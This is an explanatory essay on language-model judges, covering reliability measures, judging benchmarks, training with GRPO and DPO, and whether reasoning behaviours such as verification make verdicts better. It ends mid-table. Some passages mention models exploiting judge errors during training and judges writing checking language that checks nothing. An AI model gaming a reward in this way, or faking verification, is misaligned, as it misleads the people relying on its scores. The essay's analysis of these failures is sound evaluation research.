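# Reasoning behaviours in language-model judges: which ones make verdicts reliable, and whether they can be prompted or trained

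## What a language-model judge does and how its reliability is measured

A language-model judge, or LLM judge, is a language model that scores another model's answer or picks the best of two or more answers. Developers began using them because most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer for a program to check, and human readers are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name and carried out an early systematic study of it, with GPT-4 as the main judge.

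*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes three current uses of language-model judges: ranking models in benchmarks, choosing which of several candidate answers a system returns, and supplying the reward in training, where a second model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. An error matters more in training than in a ranking because the second model can learn to exploit it.

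Some researchers think a judge becomes more reliable when it verifies claims, splits the evaluation into parts, identifies errors and justifies its decision before giving a verdict. Testing this requires a measure of reliability, but studies of judges use "reliability" to mean several different properties.

### Formats and verdicts

A pairwise judge reads a question with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. A pointwise judge reads a single answer and scores it, say from 1 to 10. Either can also receive a reference solution to grade against. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, from 45 per question for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Pointwise scoring needs only one score per answer, though Zheng and colleagues warned that separate scores may miss small differences between answers and may drift when the judge model changes.

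Both formats can produce either a bare score, given without written reasoning, or a reasoned verdict, given after the judge writes out its reasoning. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that illustrates the difference. Three responses explain Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly calls it an illustration of quantum superposition. The second is identical except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it false. The third repeats the false version and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. A reward model (a model that outputs a number for the quality of an answer) gave them bare scores of 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, respectively. The longest response scored highest even though it was wrong, and a reader can't tell from the scores whether the swapped word had any effect.

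In this invented example, a judge explains its verdict on the correct answer and the long wrong one: "The cat stands for a system in two states at once, which is superposition. Entanglement is a link between particles. The longer answer gets the central concept wrong, and its remark about paradox does not fix that. The shorter answer is better." A reader can check each step, but a judge could just as fluently choose the longer answer and write that it gives more context. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded an elementary mathematics problem that it could solve when given the problem alone.

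### What "reliable" can mean

The oldest measure of a judge's reliability is how often it agrees with people. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. However, Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers short of time will favour whichever answer looks more plausible or is longer, so on hard questions a judge can agree with them and still be wrong.

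Judges are therefore also tested for accuracy on pairs where only one answer is objectively correct. Results on the two measures can differ widely. With the same prompt and scoring rule, GPT-4o picked the labelled answer in 79.5% of pairs from the 2023 human-preference data but in 56.6% of pairs in JudgeBench, where the labels are based on correctness. A later model, o3-mini, which reasons at length before it replies, reached 80.9% on JudgeBench at its highest setting.

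Stability, a separate property, means that a judge gives the same verdict when someone swaps the order of the answers or slightly rewords the instructions. A useful judge must be stable, but stability is far from sufficient, since a judge that gave every answer a 3 would be perfectly stable.

Finally, fixed test sets give limited information about whether a judge stays accurate while another model trains against it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that using the highest-scoring reward model on its benchmark did not ensure a good model after training, and that results could fall sharply when the reward model and the model being trained came from different lineages.

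### Swapping the order

Position bias is the tendency of a pairwise judge to favour an answer because of the order in which the two are shown. Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of similar answers in both orders, and GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases. GPT-3.5 did so in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. This was a hard test, because the answers were close enough that people might also have changed their verdicts.

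Position-consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the judge gets it right in both orders. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, then sees them again with the answers swapped (the numbers are invented):

| | Right after the swap | Wrong after the swap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the original order | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong in the original order | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

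Testing only the original order would give an accuracy of 80%. Position-consistent accuracy, which counts only pairs judged correctly in both orders, is 50%, and in 42 pairs the verdict changed when only the order of the answers did. Position-consistent accuracy cannot be calculated from the totals for each order. With 80 pairs right in one order and 62 in the other, the number right in both could be anywhere from 42 to 62.

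Real judges show gaps of this kind. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on JudgeBench. It scored 67.4% in one order, 42.3% in the other and 32.3% on position-consistent accuracy. On the correctness part of the PPE benchmark, which also has pairs with checkable answers, it was right in both orders only 30.2% of the time. Its scores in the two orders, 54.7% and 54.1%, are too similar to show this position problem.

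The score expected by chance also depends on the measure. A judge that guesses afresh each time gets 50% when each pair is shown in one order, but 25% on position-consistent accuracy, which requires a correct verdict in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer gets zero on position-consistent accuracy. Tan and colleagues set their random-guess baseline at 50%, which is correct only for a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps the same guess when the order is swapped. Some of the judges they describe as below random may therefore be inconsistent but still have some ability to identify the better answer.

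To interpret almost any table of results, readers need to know whether the judge saw each pair of responses in one order or both. Whitehouse and colleagues follow the usual convention and report results for a single random order on RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE, but for both orders on JudgeBench. One of their trained judges scores 85.7 on RewardBench and 42.0 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is harder, but part of the gap comes from the scoring rule.

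A pointwise judge avoids position bias because it scores each answer separately, but it can produce a tie by giving both answers the same score. Whitehouse and colleagues tested the same untrained Llama model on JudgeBench in both formats. Its position-consistent accuracy was 32.3% when it compared answers in pairs and 46.3% when it scored them separately, though separate scoring produced ties in 26.9% of pairs. Their trained 70-billion-parameter judges reached 60.0% in both formats.

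### Changing the wording

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrowed a statistical method that educational testers use to find out whether exam questions measure ability. They took rating prompts from published judging methods and made three near-copies of each: one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Their model assumes that every answer has a hidden quality θ, and that the probability of a rating of k or higher is

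P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here βₖ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of being rated at least k, and α sets how sharply ratings respond to quality. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β, but θ, the answer's quality, is the same for all versions. This lets the analysis separate the effect of the prompt's wording from differences in quality between answers.

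This analysis produces two numbers. Prompt consistency measures how much the spread of hidden quality among answers with the same rating changes when the prompt is reworded. It is the standard deviation of that spread across wordings divided by its mean, and Choi and colleagues accept values up to 0.10. Marginal reliability is the share of variance in estimated quality that reflects true differences rather than estimation error, with a pass mark of 0.70.

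None of the seven models passed on every criterion. When GPT-4o rated summaries, its prompt consistency was 0.05 for relevance and 0.29 for coherence, meaning it was steady on relevance but unsteady on coherence. Choi and colleagues conclude that detailed instructions make judges steadier and that written reasoning adds to the effect, but the changes seem to help only some models and to have no effect or the opposite effect on others. For GPT-4o rating the naturalness of dialogue, the figure fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions and to 0.01 with reasoning added. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 0.11 to 0.21 and then to 0.47 with the same changes. Neither change had much effect on marginal reliability, which depended more on the rating scale. For GPT-4o on naturalness, it rose from 0.57 on a three-point scale to 0.95 on a five-point one.

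Judges of generated images had the highest marginal reliability in the study, 0.80 to 0.96, but their ratings had a near-zero correlation with human ratings. On text tasks the correlation was 0.2 to 0.5. So a judge can measure something precisely without measuring what people meant it to measure. The method doesn't cover pairwise verdicts, and all seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Where the labels come from

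Five datasets appear repeatedly in research on judges. Four are test sets, and one is used mainly for training. A score on each test set measures agreement with that set's own labels.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, across chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The reasoning labels often rest on fact, such as whether code works or has a bug, while the safety labels rest partly on a policy about what a model should refuse. Some chat pairs compare a strong model's reply with a weak model's. By 2025 the best reward models scored above 95% on the benchmark, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) pointed to shortcuts in the data: correct mathematics answers used one answer format and incorrect ones another, so a judge could pick the right one without reading the mathematics.

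The successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. On most prompts, a judge must pick the one correct answer from four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time on those prompts. Malik and colleagues report scores about 20 points lower than on the original. Labels come from programs that check whether answers follow instructions, from majority votes with manual review, and from human annotation. For factuality, two language models had to agree on each label and people spot-checked the results, so that part of the benchmark partly measures agreement with other language-model judges.

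RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect small errors without being swayed by style. For chat, code and mathematics, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer. Liu and colleagues then produced each answer in three styles, from concise to long with formatting. The labels come from human checks for chat, unit tests for code and known answers for mathematics. In the "hard" comparisons, the incorrect answer has the more attractive style. A leading reward model of 2024 scored 46.6% on these, below the 50% expected from guessing.

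JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Tan and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o answers to hard exam, puzzle and programming questions, kept the questions with both right and wrong answers, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each. Automatic checkers decided which answers were right, and a second model screened out those that had failed only on formatting. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, their style gives little indication of which is right. But the model that wrote the pairs has the most trouble judging them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on a version built from its own answers.

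HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 human-labelled pairs of responses and is mainly used as training data. Three to five annotators rated each pair on a scale from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", and each wrote one or two sentences of justification. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best for each pair and dropped pairs where even those diverged widely. Agreement among annotators is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), partly because of this filtering. The labels also reflect more than correctness. Code annotators were told to weigh comments and coding style, and a reward model trained only on the code pairs scored only 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions.

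### Reward models and how developers train judges

A scalar reward model outputs a number and no text. Developers usually build one by replacing the last layer of a language model with a layer that produces a single value r, then fitting it to pairs of better and worse answers. The standard formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

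Training raises this probability for the answer that annotators preferred. In the Schrödinger scores, the correct answer leads its one-word variant by 0.01, which converts to a 50.2% probability of being preferred. The long wrong answer leads the correct one by 0.18, which converts to 54.5%.

A generative reward model writes text, typically a critique, before it gives its score or verdict. Wang and colleagues report that it uses more than 100 times as much compute per judgment as a scalar model. Their best generative model scored 75.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.7% for their best scalar model. The two started from different base models, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the critique.

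Supervised fine-tuning is one of three main ways developers train judges that produce written judgments. The model learns to reproduce example judgments written by people, a stronger model or the judge itself.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. For a judge, these might be two written judgments of the same case, one ending in the right verdict and the other in the wrong one. Training makes the preferred text more probable and the rejected text less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO needs no separate reward model.

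Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the judge writes several judgments of the same case, and training reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. If three of eight judgments are right, the average is 0.375, so those three become more probable and the other five less probable. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the judge learns nothing from the case. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judges this way, basing the reward on the verdict and not on the content of the reasoning.

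## The claim that good judging consists of particular reasoning behaviours

Training that rewards only the verdict leaves a judge free to reach it in any way, so some researchers have read trained judges' written judgments to see how they reason. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) concluded that verification, sub-goal setting, double checking, error identification and justification of the decision are "crucial" to success at judging. The idea that a short list of behaviours explains good reasoning comes from earlier work on problem-solving models, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), which *JudgeLRM* cites.

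### The origin of the list

Gandhi and colleagues studied why two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, improved by such different amounts with the same reinforcement learning. They trained the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

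They then used GPT-4o-mini to label four behaviours in the models' written reasoning: verification (checking an intermediate result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that had failed), subgoal setting (breaking the problem into steps) and backward chaining (working from the target back towards the inputs). Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any training, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking.

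That was a correlation, so they changed the behaviours directly. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen behaviours. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen, and did equally well when the example solutions displayed the behaviours but were wrong. Fine-tuning on placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35%, so the extra length did not explain the gain. In another experiment, training on mathematical web text rich in the behaviours also brought Llama up to Qwen's level, while training on similar text with few of them helped little.

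This is good evidence that the behaviours a model starts with affect how much it learns from later training on a puzzle. It is not evidence that an answer containing a check is more likely to be right than one without, nor is it direct evidence about judges.

The details of the experiment also fit JudgeLRM's list of behaviours poorly. The list includes subgoal setting but not backtracking, although "reflection", which Chen and colleagues group with double checking, is similar. Every set of behavioural examples in the experiment included backtracking, so verification and subgoal setting were never tested without it. When Llama had learned all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Gandhi and colleagues expected the useful behaviours to depend on the task.

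### Defining the behaviours

Later studies of solvers adopted the four behaviours as a classification. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) uses them as a baseline and cites two other studies that do the same. The definitions have shifted, however. That paper defines verification as checking each step of a solution against rules or data, while the labelling instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a report on training a reasoning model, define it as checking an already computed result against a known constraint. Those instructions also label any step that merely restates an earlier result as "other", which helps avoid counting language that sounds like checking but checks nothing.

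For a judge, verification means carrying out a check whose result could change the verdict. Double checking means examining something again, and it counts as verification only if the second result could differ from the first. Decomposition, which Gandhi and Chen call subgoal setting, means splitting the evaluation into smaller questions and combining the answers. *Apriel-Reasoner* adds the condition that the text must propose the intermediate target before working on it. Error identification means naming a specific flaw and where it occurs. Justification means giving reasons for the verdict, whether or not those reasons produced it.

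A judge can imitate each of these behaviours using much the same words. In the invented examples below, a judge compares two answers to a question about when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. Answer A is 16:15 and answer B is 16:05.

| Behaviour | Text that has it | Text that only sounds like it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | "14:40 plus 95 minutes is 16:15, so A is right and B is wrong." | "I have carefully checked both times, and A's is accurate." |
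| Decomposition | "First, is the time right? Second, does the working support it? A passes both and B fails the first, so A wins." | "Considering accuracy, clarity and completeness, A is better." |
| Error identification | "In its second line, B converts 95 minutes to 1 hour 25 minutes." | "B's calculation contains some inaccuracies." |
| Justification | "A is better because B's arrival time is ten minutes too early." | "A is better because it is the stronger response overall." |

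Real judgments can mix actual checks with bare assertions. Chen and colleagues annotated one in which the judge compares two sets of study notes on American history. The first set is repetitive and dates the country's founding to 1775, while the second lists fourteen dated events. A baseline judge, trained by supervised fine-tuning, scored both 5 and called both "relevant and accurate". JudgeLRM-7B corrected the date to 1776 and scored the sets 2 and 9, which agrees with all three human annotators. The correction is a real check that found an error, but the same judgment also asserts without support that "Each point listed is accurate". Chen and colleagues labelled another sentence as subgoal setting, although it sets no subgoal and only concludes that the second answer's details make it more accurate and relevant.

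### How JudgeLRM rewards a judgment

Chen and colleagues trained two judges with GRPO, starting from the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The judge reads a question and two answers, writes its reasoning between one pair of tags, and puts two scores from 1 to 10 between another pair. The training data, a set called JudgeLM, supplies the "true" scores, which GPT-4 had assigned. The reward is a sum of four parts:

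r = format + relation + absolute + confidence

- Format is 1.0 if all the tags are present and in order, −0.5 if a score falls outside the range 1 to 10, and −1.0 for severe formatting errors.
- Relation is 2.0 if the judge ranks the answers as the true scores do, and −1.5 otherwise.
- Absolute is 1.0 if both scores match exactly. It is 0.6 if the ranking is right and the two scores are off by no more than 2 points in total, and 0 otherwise.
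- Confidence is 0.2 if the ranking is right and the gap between the judge's scores is at least as wide as the true gap, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the true scores are 3 and 8, and the judge gets the tags right each time:

| Judge's scores | Format | Relation | Absolute | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 8) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| (2, 9) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
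| (4, 7) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| (8, 3) | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The reward depends mainly on the ranking, as Chen and colleagues intended. The outputs (2, 9) and (4, 7) are equally far from the true scores, but (2, 9) earns a higher reward because it exaggerates the difference between the scores, while (4, 7) understates it.

The formula does not depend on what the judge writes between the reasoning tags. The scores (3, 8) earn 4.2 whether they follow a careful check of the dates or a paragraph of nonsense. Reinforcement learning could still favour checking indirectly, since training will tend to produce more judgments with real checks if those judgments reach the right scores more often. It will equally reinforce any phrasing habit that happens to accompany right scores.

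### What the trained judge achieved

The main test was PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons that people labelled as a win, a loss or a tie. Chen and colleagues report agreement, which is the share of verdicts that match the label, and F1, which combines precision and recall. For each type of verdict, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of that type that are correct, and recall is the share of cases with that label that the judge identifies. Recall differs from agreement in their results, which implies that they averaged the scores for the three verdicts equally, so that ties count as much in F1 as wins or losses despite being rarer.

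| Judge | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no training as a judge | 63.96 | 59.81 |
| Same model after supervised fine-tuning on JudgeLM | 73.57 | 67.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model | 78.67 | 72.48 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 78.28 | 75.05 |
| JudgeLRM-7B without the absolute and confidence rewards | 75.78 | 70.36 |
| JudgeLRM-7B with an added reward for length | 78.28 | 71.34 |

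The seven-point F1 gain over the fine-tuned baseline is substantial, and keeping up with DeepSeek-R1 is impressive for a 7-billion-parameter model. The lead over DeepSeek-R1 is less secure, because DeepSeek-R1 has slightly higher agreement and almost all of JudgeLRM-7B's F1 lead depends on ties, which make up about a tenth of the test set. When Chen and colleagues left out the ties, JudgeLRM-7B had an F1 of 83.47 and DeepSeek-R1 had 83.38.

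To test whether longer reasoning was responsible, they added a reward of 0.2 for reasoning of more than 120 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and a penalty of 1.0 for reaching the length limit. F1 fell to 71.34, and they concluded that extra length alone does not help. I think the result supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that length made the judge wrong more often, because agreement stayed at 78.28. Precision rose slightly and recall fell from 75.74 to 69.19, so the judge made more false negatives and fewer false positives.

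Chen and colleagues also swapped the order of the answers in the JudgeLM validation data, which tests whether a judge's verdicts are stable but not whether they are accurate. The untrained Qwen model kept its verdict in 77.11% of cases and JudgeLRM-7B in 84.50%, close to GPT-4's 85.82%. In the remaining cases, the judge leaned towards either whichever answer came first or whichever came second. The untrained model leaned towards the first in 12.96% of all cases and the second in 9.93%, compared with 5.39% and 10.11% for JudgeLRM-7B. Training therefore more than halved the bias towards the first answer but barely changed the bias towards the second. As a result, the bias towards the second answer became the larger of the two, and the gap between them grew from 3.04 to 4.72 points.

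### Whether the behaviours are "crucial"

None of these results measures a reasoning behaviour. JudgeLRM-7B differs from the fine-tuned baseline in its training method and its reward. Judging by the history example, it also writes its reasoning before its scores, while the baseline gives its scores first. Any of these differences could account for the gain. The comparison that removes part of the reward takes out terms about the scores, so it doesn't test how a judge would perform if it stopped verifying or decomposing.

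An early version of JudgeLRM, which has since been revised, supports the claim about behaviours with the annotated history judgment. It includes no ablation, an experiment that would remove a behaviour to see whether verdicts get worse. Chen and colleagues call the behaviours emergent because the training data did not contain them. But the prompt told the judge to explain each step of its evaluation for both assistants, and listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail as criteria. A judge that goes through one answer at a time, criterion by criterion, may therefore be following instructions. Gandhi and colleagues had also found verification and subgoal setting in a Qwen2.5 model before any reinforcement learning. Before crediting the training, one would have to count the behaviours in the untrained model's judgments under the same prompt.

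The other support comes from two trend lines. Chen and colleagues divided PandaLM into five domains, such as office software and entertainment, and estimated what share of the comparisons in each needed reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning helped least in the domains with the highest shares, and JudgeLRM-7B's advantage over the fine-tuned judge was largest there. The trend for fine-tuning is weak (R² = 0.53), and with only five points, chance alone would produce a fit that good about one time in six. The trend for JudgeLRM-7B's advantage is much tighter (R² = 0.95). The model had no advantage in office software, where 6.67% of comparisons supposedly needed reasoning, and led by 4.49 points of F1 in entertainment, where 28.72% did.

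Five domains can differ in many ways besides their need for reasoning, and the estimate of that need is shaky. It is a prompted rating from 1 to 10, with 5 or above counting as "needed". In one published example, the two answers to the equation x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0 are x = 2 and x = 0. The need for reasoning was rated 3, with an explanation that described checking as simple substitution and x = 2 as correct. Substituting 2 gives −20, and neither answer is right (x = 4 is), so the explanation only sounded like verification. Even if every rating were sound, the trend would show that this training helps more on harder judgments, but not that verification or justification is the reason.

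Other groups list different behaviours. After a qualitative reading of their trained judges, Whitehouse and colleagues reported that the judges invented criteria, wrote reference answers, corrected their first assessments and drafted feedback on poor responses. Saha, Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, call the components of effective judging "understudied" because human-annotated reasoning about evaluations is lacking. I suspect the lists differ partly because the researchers were looking for different things.

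### Present, predictive and causal

The word "crucial" is a causal claim, and there are two weaker claims that people can easily mistake for it.

The weakest form of the claim is that a behaviour is present in a judge's text. Showing this requires a written definition, a labeller that can tell the behaviour from its imitation, and a count over many judgments. To show that training produced the behaviour, the count should also cover the untrained model. The counting rule matters too. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a study of solvers rather than judges, counts each behaviour at most once per response, so a response with one decisive check gets the same count as a response with ten empty ones. Its example of subgoal setting is "Step 1... Step 2...", which a labeller could find in almost any numbered list.

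A behaviour is predictive if verdicts that come with it are right more often than verdicts without it. Here the comparison has to hold the difficulty of the case fixed, since judges may check more when a case is hard. Suppose a judge sees 200 pairs (the numbers are invented):

| | Right when it checked | Right when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy pairs | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| 100 hard pairs | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
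| All pairs | 67 of 100 (67%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

Checking is associated with worse verdicts across all pairs combined, but with better verdicts when easy and hard pairs are analysed separately. Combining easy and hard pairs can also make a useless behaviour look helpful. A simple safeguard is to sample many judgments of the same pair from the same judge and compare those that contain the behaviour with those that don't.

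A behaviour is causal if changing it changes how often the judge is right. To test this, an experimenter could stop a judgment just before a check, replace the check with neutral text of the same length, and let the judge continue to a verdict. The experimenter could also train two judges on examples that match in length and topic and differ only in whether they contain real checks, much as Gandhi and colleagues did with solvers. Prompting for the behaviour is also an intervention, but a less controlled one, because a new prompt usually changes several things at once.

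A causal claim about a behaviour such as verification could mean either that it makes an individual verdict more accurate or that it gives reinforcement learning something useful to amplify. Gandhi and colleagues tested the second claim, on puzzles. JudgeLRM's claim seems closer to the first, but its evidence shows only that the behaviours are present.

### Checking language in solvers' reasoning

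Studies of models solving problems give a reason to keep these claims apart, because a model can write a lot of checking language while reasoning badly. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) gave five models Boolean satisfiability problems. Each problem lists conditions (clauses) on true-or-false variables, and the model must decide whether any assignment of values meets them all. A solver program supplies the right answer. To make the comparison fair, they picked difficulty levels at which a model got between 30% and 90% right, then labelled each sentence of its reasoning by role, such as planning, assignment, verification or backtracking.

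In 105 cases, Llama3-8B gave a wrong answer and Qwen3-14B a right one to the same problem under the same prompt. Llama's reasoning was about half as long as Qwen's, and a larger share of it was verification. Llama began checking clauses earlier, kept returning to the same operations, and started to give its answer 77.1% of the way through the text, compared with 89.8% for Qwen. Both models mentioned a similar share of the clauses, so the failures did not come from ignoring part of the problem. Sourav and Balwani call this pattern premature verification collapse, in which the model settles into repetitive checking before it has explored the problem enough.

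Part of this pattern reflects a difference in style between model families. In a comparison within one family, between Llama3-8B and the larger Llama3-70B, the wrong reasoning was still more repetitive, but it was no longer shorter and no longer contained more verification. The classifier sorts sentences by matching patterns of words, so it can't distinguish an effective check from a sentence that only sounds like one. It still measures the amount of checking language, which is what matters here, and more of that language did not reliably accompany right answers.

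A model can also check its work without describing the checks. Late in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the solution. Its checking had become implicit, so a count of verification phrases would have fallen.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They labelled 28 elements of reasoning, including verification and backtracking, in 192,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models and in 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. The elements predicted correct answers better in people than in models. People's reasoning tended to become incoherent when they went wrong, while the models' reasoning stayed highly coherent. If models behave the same way when judging as they do when solving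 problems, it will be hard to tell a bad judgment from a good one by how coherent its reasoning is.

Both studies also changed how the models reasoned, and these results give more support to the idea that behaviours matter. Sourav and Balwani noticed that on problems with no solution, Llama3-70B kept proposing and checking candidate assignments when it needed to prove that none could work. Prompting it to split the problem into cases, follow the consequences and look for contradictions raised its accuracy from 13.3% to 85%. The prompt changed the model's procedure rather than just asking it to check more. It also told the model to declare a problem solvable only after checking a complete assignment. Scoring on unsolvable problems used only the final label, so some of the gain may come from the model being more reluctant to answer "solvable".

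Li and colleagues wrote prompts that laid out the order of steps found in successful reasoning. On a dilemma, for example, the model had to isolate the competing positions, generate possible resolutions, and then trace where each one leads. For the strongest models, accuracy rose by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems and by 18.8 points on dilemmas. Weaker models lost accuracy under the same kind of guidance. Prompting a judge to follow a recommended list of behaviours could plausibly also help strong models and hurt weaker ones, as detailed instructions did in the study by Choi and colleagues.

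## Whether reasoning before the verdict beats a bare score

The most direct way to test whether reasoning helps a judge is to have one model judge the same answers with and without it. Published results from such tests seem to conflict. With Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, reasoning raised overall accuracy by 5 to 11 points in most cases. With GPT-4o and three smaller models, asking for an explanation before the score often lowered accuracy.

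The tests disagree partly because they removed different things. The Qwen3 tests switched off its thinking mode, in which it writes the long reasoning its developers trained it to produce, but the judge still wrote a short explanation before its verdict. The GPT-4o tests removed the short explanation too, leaving only a score.

### Switching off the thinking mode

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, had three sizes of Qwen3 judge pairs of answers in both modes, using JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Thinking raised overall accuracy at every size, at a high cost in tokens:

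| Qwen3 judge | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Tokens used, relative to no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 70.04 | 78.35 | 19.07× |
| 4 billion | 81.96 | 86.50 | 6.25× |
| 8 billion | 82.20 | 87.86 | 6.36× |

Thinking improved accuracy most in mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The increase in token use also varied with the material. With thinking, the 4-billion-parameter model used 11.2 times as many tokens on a set of synthetic instructions, but only 3.4 times as many on a set of safety prompts.

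In one of their mathematics cases, the judge compared two answers to the question of how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The correct count is 8, because seven of those numbers are multiples of 7 and one of them, 49, contains 7 twice. Without thinking, the judge preferred an answer that had undercounted, because its explanations were more detailed. With thinking, it worked out 7 + 1 = 8 and chose the other answer.

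On a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the judge was right without thinking but wrong with it. After thinking, it endorsed the wrong option and criticised the better answer for not fully explaining the choice of tuning fork. Zhang and colleagues attribute failures like this to reasoning that includes irrelevant considerations. This failure also looks like a gap in knowledge, which longer reasoning would not fill.

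Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, showing every pair of responses in both orders. They report accuracy for each category, and each cell in the table gives accuracy without thinking and then with it.

| Category | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 63.97 → 83.03 | 86.45 → 93.02 | 95.11 → 96.09 |
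| Difficult chat | 44.52 → 46.60 | 46.60 → 60.14 | 60.09 → 78.78 |
| Safety | 47.77 → 48.11 | 71.59 → 71.69 | 84.19 → 87.70 |
| Mathematics and code | 51.53 → 70.32 | 65.79 → 86.92 | 77.06 → 96.08 |

These results match Zhang and colleagues' findings on mathematics, code and safety. But the 4-billion-parameter model gained almost as much on difficult chat as on mathematics and code, so the benefit isn't confined to technical subjects. In some of the difficult chat pairs, one response answers the user's question and the other is a polished answer to a slightly different question, so a judge has to compare each response with the request to tell them apart.

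The smallest judge scored below 50% on difficult chat and safety, both with and without thinking, which Jayarao and colleagues describe as worse than random. With thinking on, however, it gave no readable verdict in 7.02% of difficult chat cases and 4.32% of safety cases. If those cases were counted as errors, excluding them would raise both scores to just over 50%. The judge was probably guessing in these two categories, and thinking did not change that, although it added about 19 points on ordinary chat and on mathematics and code.

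Thinking also helped in other languages. On a 20% sample of M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of the benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 84.45 with thinking and 75.57 without. Its average rose in all 23 language versions, by between 5 points in simplified Chinese and 13 in Persian. The pattern across categories was similar to the English one, with a gain of 20.32 points in mathematics and code and a loss of 0.10 in ordinary chat.

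### What thinking costs

Jayarao and colleagues describe the extra computation from thinking as small. They estimate that the 4-billion-parameter judge needed 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation with thinking on, while Zhang and colleagues put the increase at more than six times for a model of the same size.

Most of the gap comes from what each group counted. Zhang and colleagues compared tokens consumed, while Jayarao and colleagues estimated total computation, including reading the question and both answers. That reading takes the same computation whether or not the judge reasons first, and it makes up most of the total when the judge writes little. If we count only the computation spent on writing, their estimates imply an increase of 3.6 times for safety and 7.3 times for mathematics and code. A model reads its prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time, so the user's waiting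 time probably follows the higher figures.

### Reading a score from the judge's probabilities

Before a judge outputs a score, it computes a probability for every score it could give. Developers usually keep only the most likely score, but they can instead average all the possible scores, weighting each by its probability.

Suppose a judge scores two answers separately on a five-point scale (the numbers are invented):

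| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
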